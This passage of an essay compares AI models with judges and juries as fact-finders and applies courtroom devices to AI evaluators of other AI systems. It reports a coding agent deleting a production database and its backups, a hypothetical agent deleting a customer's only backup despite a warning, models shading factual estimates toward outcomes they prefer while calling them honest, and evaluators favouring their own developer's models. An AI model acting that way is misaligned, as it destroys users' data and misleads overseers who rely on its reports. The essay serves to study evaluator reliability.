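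Karp and colleagues conclude that "factual correctness" averaged 72 percent and legal reasoning less than 40 percent. The 72 percent seems to come from the other part of the exam, a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, on which the models averaged 72.0 percent in one of the set-ups. If so, the figure measures how well the models know what statutes provide, not how well they find out what happened, and it doesn't support having AI find facts and people apply the law.

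The examiners knew they were marking AI drafts, which may have made them harsher, though they denied it. GPT-4o's marks are more worrying, because it gave all three drafts 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero, and barely distinguished Bielik's draft from the others. Even the examiners had at first found the drafts convincing. Newer models would probably do much better on the exam, but the experiment is still a reason not to let one model certify another's work without checking its marks against those of human experts.

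### Evidence in a different order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT models weigh conflicting evidence, which is closer to a juror's work than finding the date of an appeal in a file. The study used six real Polish criminal cases, each shortened to a statement of the charge, a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 separate runs. The researchers varied which passage came first and compared the ratings with those of 120 people from an earlier study, who included judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers.

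Both models, like the people, gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, and it was small compared with the effect of the evidence itself. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that differences between the six cases explain about 125 times as much of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings as the order of the passages does, and about 7 times as much in GPT-4o's.

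In half of the trials, the model also had to give a rating after the first passage. This extra step raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever passage came first, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating passage came last. Splitting a decision into stages can therefore change a model's conclusion even when the evidence is the same, much as the form of a verdict can change what a jury decides.

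The researchers tried three sets of instructions to reduce these effects. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect of order by about a third of a point on the ten-point scale. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points. None of the instructions eliminated the order effect in either model. The models had to answer with only a number, so a model that first works through the evidence in writing might behave differently.

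The order of the passages should make no difference, so the researchers could detect inconsistency without knowing who was guilty. But without knowing that, they couldn't tell whether the models or the people were more often right. For example, a model that gave every defendant a 7 would be perfectly consistent, but its ratings wouldn't help distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

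Researchers have compared models with real judges mainly on applying the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

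Judges deciding such an appeal are supposed to consider precedent but not sympathy. Precedent strongly affected both GPT-4o and the law students in the same experiment, while sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, one who applies the rules and disregards everything else.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o less formalist. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had Claude write and then edited, they report asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its output acknowledged the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

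The experiment supplied the facts, so it doesn't show whether sympathy would have affected GPT-4o's findings of fact. Indifference to sympathy might seem ideal in a fact-finder, since people's preferences can distort what they believe happened. The evidence about the judges is also limited, because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case.

A second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, involved a car accident with connections to two states. Participants took the role of a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the case. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly every time. Federal judges chose correctly 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

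The results are not as bad for the judges as they seem. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. The task is also technical, and many judges would give it to a law clerk. Still, the comparison shows that a current model can apply a complicated legal rule to stated facts more reliably than busy judges do. This is a problem for any proposal to have AI decide the facts and people decide the law on the ground that people are better at law.

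Posner draws a different lesson. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he noted that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His argument holds only if experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when the rules give bad results. Some of them may have, but the experiments can't distinguish such wisdom from favoritism.

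Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this tension between rules and justice on a much larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in each case. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide according to justice.

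So the models are formalist or not depending on their instructions, and they have trouble following the law in most cases while occasionally showing mercy, as a jury does. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the instructions therefore decides, for every case the system handles, whether mercy may override the law, a question that courts have left partly to jurors.

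### What models call reasonable

An AI fact-finder might also have to answer mixed questions, such as whether the driver of the van took reasonable care. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether models make such judgments the way ordinary people do. He repeated three published studies with models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session had no memory of the others, so he could randomly assign sessions to different versions of a question, as a researcher would assign people.

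The models reproduced some patterns in people's judgments that differ from textbook accounts of the law. In judging negligence, the people in the original study put more weight on whether the defendant had done what others usually do than on the comparison textbooks often use, between the burden of a precaution and the harm it would prevent. The models' answers showed the same pattern. By that standard, whether 38 mph was careless would depend more on how fast other drivers go in the rain than on how many accidents a lower speed would prevent. The models also matched people's view that hidden fees in a contract are more enforceable than fair.

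Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o was formalist when asked to act as a judge, while Arbel wanted to know how lay people would respond, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Models can apparently do either. Arbel found them better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. He suggests that judges should use them like a dictionary, to check their intuitions, rather than to decide cases.

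Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco published a broader test, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, in September 2026. They put 25 numerical questions, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take, to 26 models from six companies and to 500 people. About half of the people gave the "reasonable" amount and half the "ideal" one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain, and some of the gaps were large.

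| What is a reasonable... | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| length for a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| time to detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| share of a carmaker's profits to spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

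Patel and colleagues read these gaps as a tendency to favor governments and companies. Another explanation is that the models know more than the participants about existing rules and practices. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final deportation order, so a model that answers "90 days" may be repeating the statute. The participants could not look anything up, and few would have known that figure. Almost all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, which is also a common legal rule.

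If this explanation is right, the models were partly answering a question of law when they should have made their own judgment. A jury that only repeated what the law permits would be a poor check on the government. Relatedly, Patel and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

One of the 25 questions was closer to a question of fact. It asked how likely a company found liable for pollution is to pollute again. The typical person's estimate was 50 percent, and the typical model's was 30 percent. Researchers could check these estimates against the records of real companies, but the study did not, so it doesn't show whether the models were biased in favor of companies or more accurate than the people.

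The models also agreed with each other more than people did on most questions. That may be an advantage if consistency is the goal, since two cyclists with identical claims should get the same result. But it makes a panel of models less useful than it seems, because twelve models that give almost the same number provide little more information than one. Jurors bring different experience of driving in the rain, so the others may not share one juror's mistake.

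The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with degrees than to those of other groups, and these differences appeared in every family of models. The researchers told the models to give only a number, without reasoning, so the results describe first impressions, whereas a jury would hear evidence and deliberate.

### When the wording or the choice of model decides

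In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answers helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such answers are. They asked 15 models whether a policy covered the loss in each of 138 short stories about insurance claims, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no," and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was covered.

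Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. Six of the models gave the same answer to nearly every story when asked a plain yes-or-no question, regardless of the facts.

The problem is smaller with a good model than these results suggest. The 15 models included GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and none was a reasoning model. One of the nine questions asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, which might also confuse a person. The strongest model, GPT-4, gave the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. That is much better than the overall result, but a policyholder whose claim was among the other 13 would still have good reason to object if a judge relied on the answer to a single question.

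The choice of model can matter even more than the wording. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five leading models and 158,388 decisions. The models advised someone who had promised to perform a contract, then received a more profitable offer, and could break the contract and fully compensate the other side. Some legal economists think breaking the contract is the right choice in such cases, while many other people think promises should be kept. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

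Neither answer misstates the facts or the law, so a court could not discover which model is right by testing both for accuracy. If it chose one to advise on such questions, it would be choosing a view about promises, perhaps without realizing it.

### What courts let judges do with AI

Newsom used AI for a question about the meaning of words, which American courts usually treat as a question of law, and relied on people for the facts. Proposals for AI fact-finders would do the reverse. According to Posner's lecture, surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI tools in some way. Draft Rule 707, the proposed evidence rule for AI, would not govern judges' use of these tools, because it concerns evidence that the parties offer.

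Quebec's courts have taken a more cautious approach that treats fact and law alike. On August 31, 2026, the heads of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed common guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analyzing or characterizing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or writing the reasons for a decision.

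The guidelines are recommendations, but some are worded as prohibitions. They state that no judge may delegate any part of the power to decide to an AI system, and that judges must not use AI to interpret disputed facts or to decide which facts are relevant. A Quebec judge who followed this advice could not ask a model whether the van was going 38 mph, let alone whether the driver was careless.

The guidelines do allow a judge to consider using AI to find information in a particular document, put events the judge has already identified in chronological order, or summarize testimony in a purely descriptive way. The guidelines distinguish two kinds of selection. *Descriptive selection* reports who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. *Normative selection* determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that.

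In the cyclist's case, a model could report that one witness put the van's speed at 38 mph and another at 29, with the transcript page for each, but it could not suggest which witness to believe. Reporting the evidence and drawing conclusions from it are both parts of fact-finding, and this rule separates them. The division roughly matches the results in Poland, where GPT-4.1 was very good at extracting details from files but poor at drawing conclusions from them.

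The distinction is hardest to apply to summaries. A summary of six hours of testimony has to leave most of it out, and deciding what to leave out requires some idea of what matters. Suppose a witness mentions in passing that the sun was in her eyes. If the model omits this, the judge may never notice that her estimate of the speed is doubtful. The guidelines require judges to check everything the model produces against their notes, the recording or the transcript. Doing so would catch the omission but lose much of the time saved, as the guidelines acknowledge.

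Under the guidelines, judges also should not give a model confidential or identifiable information, draft judgments or notes on a current case. They should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines includes whether the judge formed an independent analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. This is sensible, given evidence that judges who write down their reasons before deciding are less influenced by their feelings about the accused.

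The courts object to AI only partly because of accuracy. They describe judging as an exclusively human act and stress that a judge, unlike a model, can be held responsible for a decision, an objection that better test results would not answer. But they also object that AI systems are opaque and don't understand the law, and they plan to review the guidelines as the technology changes. The guidelines leave open the possibility of using specialized tools that the courts have tested and approved. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteer judges, about 11 percent of that court, took part in a pilot of AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026.

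The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also treats facts and law alike. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, do not count as high-risk. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must meet requirements that include data quality and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

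AI may gain more authority in private arbitration, where the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for this, and Posner thinks AI could become established there before it does in court. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the work of the association's leader, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, on an AI system that decides disputes. The system began with construction disputes decided on documents alone, so it does not have to assess witnesses' credibility. It drafts the findings and the legal conclusions, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing the award. American courts rarely set aside an arbitration award for a mistake of fact or even of law, so that arbitrator may be the last person who can correct the system's errors.

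## Which court devices carry over to AI evaluators

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge the work of other AI systems, because people cannot read everything those systems produce. Typically, a developer gives a model some work and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and asks for a score or a label such as "pass" or "fail." Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Much like a juror, the model receives a record of what happened and a rule that somebody else wrote, and it returns a verdict, with or without reasons. Developers can therefore borrow some of the devices that courts use with jurors, trial judges and experts, but others depend on features of people or trials that AI evaluators lack.

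### A deleted backup

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, to free up space on a server. The agent deletes a storage volume that held the customer's only backup. A few seconds earlier, the storage tool had printed that the volume contained backup files. The company that sells the agent has an AI evaluator review the log, then has to decide whether to compensate the customer and whether to keep selling the agent.

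In a similar incident in April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that he complained that the hosting company, Railway, let a single command wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

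In the invented case, whether a warning appeared and whether the agent had read it are questions of fact. How much care an agent must take before deleting something it can't restore is a question about the standard, which corresponds to a question of law. Whether this deletion was reckless is a mixed question.

| Question | Special verdict | General verdict | Expert report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a warning appear before the deletion? | Evaluator | Evaluator, without a separate answer | Evaluator gives an opinion, people decide |
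| Had the agent read it? | Evaluator | Evaluator, without a separate answer | Evaluator gives an opinion, people decide |
| How much care must an agent take? | People | People, who then instruct the evaluator | People |
| Was the deletion reckless? | People, from the evaluator's answers | Evaluator | People, who may also check the log |

Under the special verdict, the people who decide whether the deletion was reckless must accept the evaluator's findings. Under the expert-report model, they may reject the findings, but this makes little difference if nobody opens the log. The company could also use a general verdict with written questions. The evaluator would decide whether the deletion was reckless and also report its findings, so that people could check whether the decision and the findings were consistent.

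Even the factual questions need precise wording before they go to an evaluator. "Had the agent read the warning?" could mean that the warning was in the text the model received before it issued the command, which anyone can check in a complete log. It could also mean that the warning affected what the model did next, which the log may not show. A company that wants to avoid paying would prefer the second meaning, because it is much harder to prove. As with verdict forms in court, whoever writes the questions has some control over the result.

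### Asking one question at a time

A special verdict can constrain an AI evaluator more tightly than it constrains a jury. Jurors usually hear the whole trial before they see the form, and by then many of them favor one side. A developer can put each question to a fresh copy of the model, with none of the other questions in its context. The developer can also cut the log off just before the deletion, so that the copy used to decide whether a warning appeared gets no information about the customer's loss. The severity of the loss, which can sway mock jurors, would then have no effect on the answer.

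Asking AI evaluators about each item separately seems to weaken the influence of an overall impression. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on five competencies. Such scores naturally rise and fall together because good writers tend to be good at several things, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part explained by essay quality and measured the correlation between what remained. A correlation there suggests a halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to every item. Among the cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when they scored all five competencies in one response and 0.16 when they scored each in a separate call. Five of the six models improved.

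Trained human raters show the halo effect too. On two sets of English essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people who scored the same essays. Sunkavalli's earlier, preplanned comparison suggested the opposite, so he considers the question open. Some researchers already judge one criterion at a time by default, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. The halo effect may matter less for findings of fact, because a general impression is less likely to sway a judgment about whether a line appears in a log than one about whether an essay is well argued.

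The order of the form also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that if the score comes before the reasons, the model commits to it and then generates reasoning to justify it. An evaluator's form can easily require the reasons first, which worked better for the judges in Liu's experiment.

Asking a model separate questions doesn't keep its preferences out of the answers if it knows what an answer will lead to. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet in which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and otherwise to a bad one. In other runs the two causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would favor the good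 cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

How many spots the world's giraffes have is as purely factual a question as any on a verdict form. In one run, a bet would benefit a good cause only if the figure was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with about 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning. The bet is artificial and nobody has good evidence about giraffe spots, so an evaluator should have less room to adjust its answer this way when a log plainly contains a warning. It would have more room if the log were partly missing, or if the question were what the agent "could have known."

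Courts can sometimes keep jurors from knowing the consequences of their answers, but models often infer the purpose of a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

Hiding a particular piece of information can still work. Betley and colleagues also had coding agents choose the best of four answers, which all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents favored answers labeled with the names of more capable models, and usually those from their own developer. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. Telling them, more vaguely, to load only what a fair assessment required worked for Anthropic's Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex. A company would therefore do better to delete the agent's name from the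 log than to ask the evaluator to be fair.

### Replaying the record

Appeal courts defer to trial judges largely because the trial judge saw the witnesses and because hearing them again would be expensive. Neither reason applies strongly to an AI evaluator that works from a log, because a reviewer can read the same log and rerunning the evaluation is inexpensive. Finality still matters because the customer eventually needs an answer, but it is a poor reason to accept a finding that someone could recheck in a minute. Clear-error review is therefore a poor fit for AI evaluators, and de novo review makes more sense for any finding important enough for a person to look at.

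Repeating an evaluation shows whether the answer is stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts changed when a model judged the same question again at a setting that lets its output vary. The paper counts the changed verdicts as incorrect, but a change shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Most of the models Sunkavalli tested scored so consistently that a single call was enough, but they differed greatly in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Averaging a hundred runs of Sonnet 4.6 would reduce the random variation in its scores but not their harshness.

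Replay also depends on the model staying unchanged and available. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so Sunkavalli has no results for it on the English essays. A company that wants its evaluations to remain open to appeal would have to preserve the evaluator as well as the log.

A reviewer can also ask the evaluator the same question in different words. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the instructions and rating scales for 10 reasoning models. When the models judged whether answers to questions were correct, these choices rarely affected accuracy but consistently affected leniency. Detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed it by as much as 56.1 points.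 The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can also affect verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept every description the same. Across 35 combinations of evaluator and test, the reversed rubric never matched the original verdicts better than rerunning the original rubric did, and every evaluator was affected to some degree.

The most informative way to replay a case is to change its facts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the substance and changes after a small edit that alters it. A tester could reword the log of the deleted backup, and then separately remove the line with the warning. An evaluator that still reports a warning after the second edit is unreliable, however often it agrees with other evaluators. Courts cannot rerun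 a trial with one witness's answer changed, so they have no equivalent test.

The test is harder to use for recklessness because someone has to decide which edits should change the verdict. People may disagree about whether the deletion would still be reckless if the warning had been one line among two hundred, or if the customer had told the agent to hurry. Until they agree, the tester has no correct answer to compare with the evaluator's.

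### Combining votes and findings

A jury's verdict carries weight partly because several people with different experience reached it. Copies of one model share their training and therefore most of their mistakes, and using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

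If *k* models vote and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the panel is worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences.

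Human labelers disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

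Voting rules designed for juries, including unanimity, therefore offer less protection with a panel of models. Adding a human reviewer might help more than adding several models, though Kohli did not test mixed panels.

AI evaluators can express uncertainty better than jurors can. A juror's yes doesn't show how sure the juror is, but an evaluator can report a probability for each finding, and how likely one finding is if another is true. Suppose part of the log is missing, and the evaluator puts the chance that the warning reached the agent at 80 percent, and the chance that it named the right volume, if it did reach the agent, at 60 percent. Each finding is more likely than not, but the probability of both is only 48 percent. Whoever designs the form can decide in advance whether the standard of proof applies to each finding or to the whole claim. The combined figure is reliable only if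 the evaluator's probabilities are, and somebody would have to test those on cases with known answers.

### Normative smuggling

The case for confining an AI evaluator to the facts is that people can check its findings. Anyone with the log can see whether a warning appeared, and a developer can measure how often the evaluator gets such questions right. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers some support. With a rubric, small models scored exam answers the same as the most expensive models did, and the choice of model accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores. Without a rubric, scores rose and differed more between models. But nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. A log can supply something like an official answer on whether a warning appeared, but not on whether the deletion was reckless.

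The case against confinement is that it can hide value judgments in the questions and the labels. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls one form of this *normative smuggling*. When a word has several legitimate meanings, a model may choose one by its own criteria instead of the user's, and present the result as neutral or inevitable. The paper's example is a manager who asks which applicant is most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or working well in a team, but the model may simply name one applicant, and the manager may take the answer for an objective assessment.

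A rule against words like "reckless" would still let the evaluator report, in the case of the deleted backup, that the agent "ignored a clear warning." The phrase looks like a finding of fact, but "ignored" suggests that the agent should have acted on the warning, and "clear" suggests that a careful agent would have understood it. Anyone who accepts both words has little left to decide. The limit on expert testimony in *Diaz*, the case of the drug courier, has the same weakness. A report that quoted the warning and gave the time between it and the deletion would leave more of the judgment to people.

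Defining the terms helps only up to a point, because a defined word can still be vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have a single meaning without a sharp boundary. The company can specify that "reckless" means going ahead despite a known risk of permanent loss, but the evaluator will still see cases in which the risk was slight or the warning was oddly worded. If the form allows only yes or no, these cases will look as clear as the rest.

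A label like "fail" can also hide a decision about which harms matter most. In a case described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an evaluator failed an agent's work because the agent had not flagged a stray piece of punctuation. A human expert objected that this gave a typo more weight than a three-year commercial lock-in. The expert could see the problem only because the evaluator had given its reasons along with the label.

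When many evaluators agree, a contested reading can look even more like a fact. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. The rubric could legitimately be read as giving more weight to the correct final answer or to the legal reasoning behind it, and the examiners disagreed about which reading to follow. The more capable models converged on one reading. The only model that sided with the human minority could not use the rubric properly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think such convergence may be more troubling than open disagreement, because it suggests a consensus that doesn't exist.

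The courts' tests for mixed questions favor having people decide what counts as reckless. The question depends partly on values, which *McConney* treated as a reason for appeal courts to decide for themselves. In *Lakeridge*, the Supreme Court favored deference partly because a ruling on such unusual facts would do little to guide other cases. By contrast, thousands of customers may ask a popular coding agent to free up disk space, and the same evaluator may judge every one of those runs, so a human ruling on when a deletion is reckless would guide all those judgments.

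But courts rely on the losing side to bring them such questions. A coding agent has no lawyer, and a customer may never see the evaluation, so the company has to find the doubtful cases itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to do this that Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, has presented for content moderation. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This could catch a deletion that counts as reckless under one wording but not under another. It would probably miss a disagreement like the one over the Thai essays, because models that adopt one of two legitimate readings may apply it under every paraphrase.
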